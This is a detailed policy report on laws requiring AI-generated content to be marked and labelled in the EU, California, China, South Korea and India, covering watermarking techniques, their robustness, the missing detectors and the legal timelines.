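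AB 853 extends the law to companies that distribute content. From January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. They must let users inspect that data and may not knowingly remove it. Websites that host generative systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures.

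From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must let users embed a hidden record of origin in the pictures and recordings they take. If enough genuine photographs carry this proof, people have less need to prove that other images are fake.

### China's labels and platform checks

The visible and hidden labels that China's 2025 measures require also apply to text. The details are in GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard.

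Under the standard, a visible text label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus the word for "generated" or "synthesised". On an image, the characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel image. A video label must last at least two seconds. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

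The hidden label goes into the file's metadata and lists the content's reference number and the service that made it. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining that the user is now responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months.

Platforms that spread content must check the metadata of what users upload. What they do next depends on what they find:

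| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content as AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The platform then adds its own details to the metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and must check their labelling material.

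The three levels are a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because a platform that relies on traces will sometimes be wrong. But a platform may still publicly mark a human illustrator's work as suspected AI-generated content because her style resembles an image generator's.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they are using it and to label the output. Under the implementing decree, companies can label most output with a machine-readable mark if they also tell the user at least once, in words or speech, that AI made it. Realistic synthetic sound, images and video need a notice that users can clearly recognise, but artistic works are subject to a lighter rule similar to the EU's. These duties apply to AI businesses, so the Act does not require a person who downloads a realistic clip and posts it elsewhere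 to label it.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries apply to synthetic audio and visual content that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. They exclude text and routine editing done in good faith. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the uploads they confirm are synthetic. The government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture.

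The table compares the laws on the four duties.

| Law | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | Notice of interaction | Detection tool | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Deep fakes and some text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 942 | Yes | At the user's choice | No | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the visible label | No, but platforms must check | Yes |
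| South Korea | Optional for most output | Yes for realistic media | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No, but large platforms must check | No |

### A news article polished by AI

If a reporter in Madrid asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in her article on a hospital closure, EU law requires neither a mark nor a label because this is standard editing. If she asks it to restructure the article and make it livelier, the chatbot's provider must mark the result. Her newspaper must also label the article unless somebody reviews its substance and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers already do both, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that media companies that sign the transparency code can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

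If an AI tool rewrites the opening of an article after an editor has approved it, the European Commission considers that the labelling exception no longer applies. The newspaper must then label the article or have someone review it again.

When a chatbot corrects the grammar of an 800-word article, it usually generates the whole article again, so a provider that watermarks every long answer will mark it. The guidelines exempt the corrected text from the marking requirement but do not forbid providers from marking it. A reader who runs the article through a detector could then wrongly conclude that AI wrote it.

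The labelling rules in California and India do not cover the article because it is text. China's measures do cover text and have no exception for editorial review, so a Chinese newspaper that published the livelier version would have to declare it as AI-generated.

### A satirical deep fake without its context

A satirical magazine in Brussels makes a video of a finance minister burning banknotes to heat his office. The video opens with a title card showing the magazine's name and a notice that the images were made with AI. This is evidently satire, and the card should satisfy the lighter disclosure rule. A stranger then cuts the first five seconds, including the title card, and reposts the rest with the caption "Caught on camera".

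The stranger has no duty under Article 50 because he did not use AI to make the video, so he is not a deployer. Neither is the platform that hosts his post. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but does not require them to. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks of disinformation, and lists prominent marking of deep fakes as one way to do so.

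A regulator could ask whether the magazine should have expected this. Deployers must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, but not every later use by third parties. The magazine would have a good defence if it had shown the video only to subscribers, but a weaker one if it had posted it on an open social network, where people constantly repost clips. A small label throughout the video would still have appeared in the clip, but the lighter rule exists so that satirists don't have to include one.

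China's rules cover the repost better. The platform must read the metadata and tell viewers that the video is AI-generated, and the stranger must declare this too. From 2027, large platforms in California must let viewers inspect the hidden record. Both approaches depend on the mark surviving the edit, and viewers would not learn from either that the video was a joke.

### An AI agent on a forum

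If a vitamin company deploys an AI agent to answer questions and recommend products on a public health forum, all three EU duties described above may apply. The agent's provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI. The provider must also mark the text the agent posts, but not its private reasoning or browser clicks. The company must label posts that inform the public about health, unless a person reviews their substance before they appear and the company takes editorial responsibility.

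The mark will often be missing from forum posts, because many are shorter than 200 tokens and even a signatory to the code doesn't have to watermark text that short. The notice of interaction works at any length, so it is the most useful of the three here.

The guidelines also expect an agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. This would help readers of the health forum, who would learn that a vitamin company was talking to them. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, and a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty. A hobbyist who posts under a pseudonym would also have to give up anonymity to use an agent.

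Messages that agents post on the forum need no mark if only other agents read them, because they count as communication between machines. This exclusion no longer applies once people can read them too.

SB 942 doesn't cover text posts. California's 2018 law on bots might cover them, because it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.

### Whether labels change what people believe

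Labels may do little to stop people from being persuaded or deceived. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

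Results for deep fakes are more worrying. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or moral wrong, and some first read a warning that it was fake. Most participants who read the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this.

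Labels can also reduce trust in true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

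The reply to the first experiment is that a label should not necessarily make an argument less persuasive, because a good reason to support a policy is still good once the reader knows an AI wrote it. The stated aim of Article 50 is to help people make informed decisions, and the labels worked on that measure, since 94.6% of participants absorbed the information.

This reply is much weaker for deep fakes. A fake confession gives no reason to think anyone guilty, so a viewer who knows it is fake and still counts it as evidence has made a mistake that the label failed to prevent. The trouble is partly that the label describes how someone made the content, not whether it is true. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives people too little information. "AI MODIFIED" on a photograph of a protest could mean that someone sharpened the banners in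 a misleading way or invented half the crowd. Naming the change would be more useful, and the transparency code encourages signatories to add a second layer of detail behind the icon.

Partial labelling can also mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found, in *The Implied Truth Effect*, that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Article 50 leaves many deep fakes unlabelled, because it exempts private individuals and fraudsters will ignore it. If Europeans get used to seeing the icon, some may take its absence as a sign that a video is real.

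These objections apply less to the machine-readable mark, because it can be useful without changing any viewer's mind. A platform can use it to limit how widely a fake spreads, and a journalist can use it to check a video before broadcasting it.

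## Whether the marks can be detected and survive editing

A mark is only useful if software can still find it after people have cropped, copied or rewritten the content. The AI Act therefore requires marking techniques to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it does not define these terms. The European Commission paid for two studies of how well existing techniques perform: *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) and *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026).

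Under Puccetti's definitions, which are not legally binding, a technique is effective if it separates AI text from human text, and robust if it is mature and survives editing. It is reliable if it works across subjects and outsiders cannot easily forge the mark, and interoperable if one detection method can cover every provider. Neither expert found a technique that meets all four criteria. The table simplifies their ratings.

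| Technique | Effective | Robust | Reliable | Interoperable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes, while attached | No | Yes | Yes, if providers share a standard |
| Image or video watermark | Yes | Against ordinary edits | Mostly | Not yet |
| Text watermark | In longer text | Partly | Mostly | Only if providers share keys or detectors |
| Logging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |

### Signed metadata

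Under C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata, the image generator calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. It adds a note that AI made the picture and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed. False alarms are very rare, and a forger would need the private key.

A valid signature shows who signed the note, but not whether it is true. Fritz points out that C2PA does not require anyone to verify what the signer wrote and allows expired and even revoked certificates.

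The larger weakness is that the note easily gets lost. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many social networks strip metadata to save space or protect privacy. If the estate agent in Lyon sends a colleague a screenshot of the retouched flat, the record disappears even though nobody meant to hide anything. Text pasted from a Word file also loses its record. People therefore can't tell from a missing record whether AI made the content.

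### Watermarks in pictures and sound, and logging

An image watermark slightly alters the pixels in a pattern determined by a secret key, and an audio watermark does the same to the sound. People don't notice the change, but a detector with the right key can find it, even in a copy that has lost its metadata.

Some tools add the pattern to a finished picture, while others build it in during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The Tree-Ring method hides rings in that noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to look for them. Fritz notes that this method lowers the quality and variety of the pictures, and that a neural network can learn the pattern. A newer method, the PRC watermark, avoids the quality loss by choosing a new pattern for each picture.

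According to Fritz, good image watermarks survive resizing, mild cropping and compression, and produce almost no false alarms. Heavy cropping, added noise or regeneration by another model can destroy them. His evidence on Google's SynthID, the best-known deployed system, comes largely from Google.

With logging, the provider keeps a copy or a compact fingerprint of everything its system generates, without adding a mark to the content. It later checks whether a given text or picture resembles anything in the database. Puccetti rates logging as the technique that best withstands edits to text, because a paraphrase still resembles the original. But the provider has to store every answer, which is costly and bad for privacy, and outsiders cannot search the records without its help. The EU's transparency code makes logging and fingerprinting optional.

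### Counting green words

Text is harder to watermark than pictures because changing a single word can change the meaning. Adobe traces one of the founding methods to *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each token, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a random-looking number.
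2. That number splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes with every token.
3. The software makes green tokens more likely. Red tokens remain possible, so the model can still use a word it needs.
4. Later, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. Someone who has never seen the lists will pick green tokens about half the time, so 200 tokens of human writing should contain about 100. If the detector counts 130, the score is

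z = (130 - 100) / √(200 x 0.5 x 0.5) = 4.24

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Only about one in 90,000 human-written texts would score this high. The score is above the threshold of 4 used in Puccetti's example, so the detector would report a watermark.

If the passage has only 50 tokens, still 65% green, the score falls to 2.12, which about one human text in 60 would reach by chance. At that share, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold. The code's exemption for text under 200 tokens therefore makes statistical sense. But according to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended it on grounds of quality.

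Predictable text has the same problem. If only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =", the software has no choice to influence. In a 200-token passage where half the tokens are forced, the count would be about 115 and the score would again be 2.12. Computer code and factual prose often leave few choices.

Translation removes the pattern altogether if the program that translates the text doesn't use the same watermark, because it chooses every word afresh.

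### The watermark in Claude

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Puccetti describes SynthID-Text as a knockout tournament. With three lists, for example, the model draws eight candidate tokens using its normal probabilities, then uses the first list to cut them to four, the second to cut them to two and the third to pick one. The detector again checks whether the chosen tokens fit the key's lists more often than expected by chance.

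Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. Models launched since 2 August 2026 carry it from the start, and the company is adding it to older ones. Claude also attaches C2PA records to some file types, including PNG and JPEG.

A detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on the text. The warning is right about translation but mostly wrong about light tidying. When Claude corrects only grammar, it copies nearly all the author's words and chooses few tokens itself. In the reporter's 800-word article on the hospital closure, Claude might choose 40 of roughly 1,070 tokens. Under the green-list method, with 65% of those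 40 green, the score would be about 0.4, far too low for the watermark to be detected.

The technique therefore fits the Act's exemption for standard editing quite well. It does not fit the Commission's exemption for translation, because Claude chooses every word of a translation and so marks it. The think tank CEPA points out that many people who write in English as an additional language use AI to improve their writing. A detector cannot distinguish their heavily edited work from text that Claude wrote from scratch.

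### Editing, forgery and false alarms

Researchers have tested whether text watermarks survive editing mostly in the laboratory. Puccetti cites a 2023 study by Kuditipudi and colleagues, who could reliably detect marked text from as few as 35 tokens after replacing up to half of them at random. The result depended heavily on how much choice the model had over each token. Random replacement is also a poor approximation of human editing, which changes whole sentences.

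Puccetti's ratings are more cautious. He judges that changing a "moderate amount" of the words in a text of about 200 words weakens detection, but he did not run new measurements. Paraphrasing with a second AI model can remove the mark entirely. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues offered a proof that, under certain assumptions, anyone can remove any text watermark without harming the text. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that attack systematically in 2025 and found that watermarks can resist it in practice. Watermarking can therefore still be useful, but the proof is a reason not to treat a missing watermark as evidence that a human wrote the text.

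Marks also survive editing better in longer text. Under the green-list method, a 1,000-token answer with 65% green tokens scores about 9.5, and still scores about 4.7 if editing destroys the pattern in half of it. A 200-token answer with the same share of green tokens falls to 2.1 when edited to the same extent.

A mark that survives editing makes forgery easier. Someone could take a marked answer about a medicine and change only the word "unsafe" to "safe". The detector would still attribute the text to the provider, although the provider's model had written the opposite. Signed metadata would expose the change, but the forger can discard it. Puccetti concludes that combining the two techniques doesn't fully solve the problem.

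The right rate of false alarms depends on how many texts people check. Researchers commonly report how much AI text a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human text. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly accuse about 100 students. Puccetti notes that busy providers may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. In the green-list example, that limit raises the threshold to about 4.75 and the necessary length from 178 tokens to about 250.

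False alarms also add up across providers. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 82 signatories to the part of the transparency code that commits providers to build a detector. If a newspaper ran a human-written article through 82 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 56%. If each detector's rate were one in a million, the chance would be about one in 12,200. A common system for detecting everyone's marks is therefore useful only if each detector has a very low false-alarm rate.

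### Whether watermarking makes writing worse

After Anthropic announced its watermark, some critics argued that any technique that influences a model's word choice must make its writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed.

The critics have a point about the original green-list method, which raises the probability of some words, although Puccetti thinks readers can't perceive the effect. The critics' argument is much weaker against SynthID-Text as Anthropic uses it. A random number normally decides whether the model writes "grey" or "overcast", and the watermark only changes where that number comes from. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice.

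The main evidence on whether watermarks reduce text quality comes from Google, which served watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Across almost 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers in the rates of thumbs up and thumbs down. In a separate side-by-side comparison, human raters also saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that ordinary readers don't mind the watermark, though Google has an interest in the result and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose. Such ratings could also miss a loss of variety across many answers to the same question. Fritz describes this problem in some image watermarks, where each picture looks fine but the collection is too uniform.

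### How many image generators add marks

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators more than a year before the EU's duty began to apply. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the pictures, the documentation and any public code for marks. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), including some that marked only part of their output.

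| Type of system | Tested | With some marking |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps using another company's disclosed model | 15 | 6 |
| Systems hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that don't disclose their model | 15 | 3 |

Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark, with one using both. The true number using watermarks may have been higher, because the researchers could test only for watermarks with a public detector. Adoption has probably risen since the duty began, but the gap between large companies and small apps is likely to last longer, because it comes from how the apps get their models.

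### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The watermark is usually added in a separate step by the surrounding software, so whoever runs the model can skip it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make popular open image models, use a public watermarking library with some of them, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no such watermark in many of the apps built on those companies' models.

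Developers can instead train the mark into the model itself. Stable Signature, for example, adjusts the part of an image model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture contains a fixed signature. Puccetti considers this the best available approach for text from open models, but its signal is weaker than that of an ordinary watermark. Retraining a downloaded model may weaken the mark further. Puccetti opposes restricting open models to solve the problem.

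If content has no mark, the remaining option is software that looks for typical traces of AI. Fritz reports that such detectors are often 80% to 99% accurate on material like their training data, but do worse on output from new generators. They are too unreliable to be the only evidence for accusing someone of faking a picture.

### The missing detectors

California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to offer a free detection tool since 2 August 2026. That month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for tools from 13 companies that seemed large enough for the law to cover, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one company's tool recognised all the test images from its own generator.

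Indicator was reasonably cautious in calling the seven gaps apparent breaches of the law, since it relied on outside estimates of traffic and a company might dispute that the law covers it. The failures of the existing tools raise more concern about the technique, because a detector should find its own company's marks more easily than anyone else's.

Anthropic was not in the test because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or video. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised a detector for its text watermark but had not released one by mid-August. Until Anthropic releases the detector, outsiders can't check Claude's text for the watermark or test how well the watermark survives editing.

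### What "technically feasible" excuses

According to a legal commentary cited by United Nations University, the Act's feasibility clause requires the "best reasonably available solutions", not a guaranteed result. The transparency code is based on a similar view. Jones Day (2026) explains that it usually calls for two layers of marking because no single technique yet meets all four requirements.

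A provider that gives its pictures both signed metadata and a well-tested watermark can make a good case that these marks are effective, robust and reliable, without relying much on the clause. Interoperability is harder to show, because C2PA is a common standard for metadata but each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). They can use a standard interface, a public signal in the content that points to the right detector, a shared detector or something equally good.

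The clause matters much more for text. It can excuse a provider whose watermark is absent from a short reply, too faint to detect in a list of facts, or lost after a thorough paraphrase. Without the clause, probably no provider of a general chatbot could comply.

The clause is a weak defence for a company with no detector, since six of the companies in Indicator's test had built one. California's rule that hidden disclosures must be very hard to remove has a similar qualification, but a company that marks its pictures only with metadata would struggle to rely on it, because more durable watermarks exist.

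The provider of an app built on an open-weight model can't rely on the clause just because other people could run the same model without adding marks. The provider controls its own system's output and can add metadata and a watermark to each picture before the user downloads it.

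## Effective dates and transitional periods

An image app that left its pictures unmarked in October 2026 broke EU law if its provider had launched it in September, but not if the provider had launched it in June. To work out whether a company is in breach, one has to separate four kinds of date:

- **Entry into force:** the law takes legal effect, though it may not yet require anything of anyone.
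- **Application:** companies must obey a particular duty.
- **Start of enforcement:** an authority can investigate and punish a breach.
- **End of a transitional period:** models or systems that were already on the market must comply too.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for GPAI models applied from 2 August 2025, the AI Office's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and the extra time for older models to comply ends on 2 August 2027.

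The 2026 amendment postponed the application of the high-risk rules, although the law firm White & Case describes it as delaying their "enforcement". A company that ignores those rules in mid-2027 will therefore not be in breach of them. If legislators had delayed only enforcement, the company would be in breach, although no authority could yet fine it.

The American state laws are simpler, because enforcement can begin on the day a duty applies.

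| Date | Law | What starts or ends | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China, generative AI measures | Security assessments and registration | Application |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act | No duties yet | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | EU AI Act | First bans on particular uses | Application |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | GPAI duties | Application |
| 1 September 2025 | China, labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels | Application |
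| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Application |
| 1 January 2026 | California AB 2013 | Training-data disclosures | Application |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea, AI Basic Act | All duties, with fines suspended | Application |
| 20 February 2026 | India, intermediary rules | Labels and metadata | Application |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Changes to the AI Act | Entry into force |
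| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | AI Office's powers over GPAI providers | Start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Marks, labels and notices | Application |
| 2 August 2026 | California SB 942 | Hidden disclosures and detection tools | Application |
| 1 October 2026 | Connecticut SB 5 | Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | Application |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Extra time for older generators to mark output | End of transitional period |
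| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Bans on "nudifiers" and on generating child sexual abuse material | Application |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | All duties | Application |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | All duties except frameworks and audits | Application |
| 1 January 2027 | California SB 942, as amended | Duties of large platforms | Application |
| 1 January 2027 | Connecticut SB 5 | Anonymous reporting channels | Application |
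| 22 January 2027 at the earliest | South Korea, AI Basic Act | Fines | Start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Extra time for GPAI models from before August 2025 | End of transitional period |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Application |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and annual audits | Application |
| 1 January 2028 | California SB 942, as amended | Duties of camera and phone makers | Application |
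| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules on high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Application |

Companies got very different amounts of notice. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025), giving developers three months' notice. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, giving developers just over a year. India's government gave companies ten days' notice.

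### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Published accounts of the Illinois law disagree about its dates. The opening summary of a Davis Wright Tremaine article gives 2028 as the date for only the framework and the audit. The article later lists core duties, including transparency and incident reports, as "beginning January 1, 2028". Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

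The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (section 99), so any duty without its own date starts then. Only the framework (section 10(a)) and the audit (section 10(d)) have a later date. The disclosure statement, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements therefore all start in 2027. Wilson Sonsini reads the law the same way.

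In Illinois, section 25 sets no later start date for the penalty on a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer broke its Californian framework in June 2027, the Illinois Attorney General could argue that the penalty already applied. The developer would reply that its duty under Illinois law to comply with a framework begins only in 2028, and that there can be no penalty without a duty. The developer seems to have the better argument, though California could still sue over the same breach.

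The audit duty starts slightly later for some companies, because a new large developer has 90 days before it applies. A frontier developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, and its audit duty begins on 31 March.

### Three models under the EU sequence

Under Article 113 of the AI Act, the GPAI chapter applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101 on fines. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes are in a different chapter, which applied only from 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the AI Office could make requests of providers but could not enforce them. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the timetable for older models is a year later than for newer ones.

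| Model placed on the EU market | Provider must comply from | AI Office can enforce from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| October 2025 | The day of release | 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | The day of release | The day of release |

The provider of a model released in July 2025 has two years to prepare. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does not have to retrain the model to undo past actions. It can also leave gaps in the summary of its training data if the information is lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as it explains them.

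The model released in October 2025 is the difficult case. If its provider published no training summary, it was in breach from the day of release, though the AI Office could do little about it until its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. If the summary was still missing on that date, the breach was continuing and the AI Office could act. But if the provider skipped adversarial testing before release and then did it properly in the spring of 2026, a fine would punish conduct that ended before the AI Office could impose fines, and the provider could invoke the general principle against retroactive penalties.

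The compliance deadline for the September 2026 model could depend on how it was made. If the provider made it by giving the July 2025 model another year of reinforcement learning, the provider could claim to have until August 2027, citing the Commission's rule that later training does not create a new model. The Commission relies on that rule for unreleased versions, so it could not easily abandon the rule here. It could answer that courts read exemptions narrowly, and that legislators meant to spare providers the work of documenting old models, not to exempt new capabilities.

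### The amendment passed six days before the deadline

The European Union's rules on high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the harmonised standards that companies needed were behind schedule, and many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies had not been set up on time. In recital 40 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, EU legislators concluded that keeping the date would raise costs unjustifiably.

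The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, in a package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity. According to White & Case, legislators split off the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old one, 2 August 2026. They signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. If they had missed the August deadline, a company selling recruitment software would have had to follow the high-risk rules until the amendment took effect.

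The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than these two dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies can plan for them and nobody can delay the rules by delaying a standard, but the standards could be late again.

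As the law firm Steptoe points out, the dates for the GPAI duties, the existing bans and most of the transparency duties did not change. If a firm builds a hiring tool on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider already has to evaluate the model, but the firm has no high-risk duties for the tool until December 2027.

### How the marking deadline became 2 December

The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. The final text gives systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, and Parliament's negotiators wanted 2 November 2026. EU legislators explained in recital 38 that providers needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

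Extra time for high-risk systems ends when the provider significantly changes the design, but the marking rule has no such condition. This left a loophole during the transitional period. If an app launched in June 2026 and switched to a new image model in September, its provider could claim that it was still the same system and had until December to comply. The AI Office could have answered that the new model made it a new system. Anthropic cautiously watermarked its new Claude models from the start. Since 2 December, the argument matters only for past breaches.

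### Compliance in the year without enforcement

Many companies appear to have waited for the AI Office to get its powers before publishing their training summaries. Researchers found no summary from the leading developers in January 2026, and many companies published theirs only around 2 August.

California's AB 2013 applied from 1 January 2026 and, unlike the EU rules, had no initial year without enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic both published training-data documents for California, but the researchers could not find an EU summary from either company that month. This suggests that enforcement made the difference, but does not prove it, because California asks for less detail and the companies may have done the easier task first.

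Many companies made promises about safety a year before the Commission could fine them. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and by early August more than two dozen companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing carried little risk at that stage, because the Commission had said that in the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

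The timing of published safety frameworks is weaker evidence still. In December 2025, days before SB 53 began to apply, Anthropic published a framework written for the law, so the law's start date probably affected when that document appeared. But Anthropic had published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when none of them had a legal duty to do so.

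South Korea's AI Basic Act applied in full from 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The EU's year between application and enforcement had a fixed end, so a company could schedule its work to finish in July 2026, and some apparently did. A Korean company knows only the earliest date on which it could be fined. This might encourage it to comply early or to wait for an announcement, but the arrangement is too recent to tell which.

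### Whether cut-off dates reward early release

In principle, a cut-off date gives companies a reason to release models before it. A provider that released a GPAI model on 1 August 2025 got two more years to comply than one that released it a day later. SB 53 has a similar but milder effect. A developer that deployed a model on 31 December 2025 did not have to publish a transparency report for it unless the developer later modified the model substantially.

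There is little sign that the leading developers rushed releases to gain the extra two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Either could have launched a week earlier if it had put much value on the extra time. Other companies may still have hurried, and the extra time offered little benefit to a company that had just signed the Code.

The incentive is much stronger for high-risk systems, where the exemption has no end date unless a public authority will use the system. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the provider first placed a unit of that type and model on the market. A company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It is too early to know whether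 companies will do this. Software firms may find it unattractive, since it would limit how they could improve the product.

### Releases that reached Europe late

Legal duties might also delay releases. In June 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU.

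Across the two markets, the researchers counted 68 delays or non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model available. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late. The model was ranked highest during that delay, although software developers could use it from the start.

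The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. In the first five months of 2026, when the GPAI duties already applied, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. This is good evidence that duties without enforcement did not keep models out of Europe, but the data end before the AI Office got its enforcement powers. The researchers also relied on public sources to attribute delays, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product is unfinished.

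John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take account of the risk that regulation delays access to new models. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the researchers think companies faced greater barriers in the EU because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. If so, uncertainty about the rules caused part of the delay, and earlier guidance could have reduced that uncertainty.

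### Duties that apply before their standards exist

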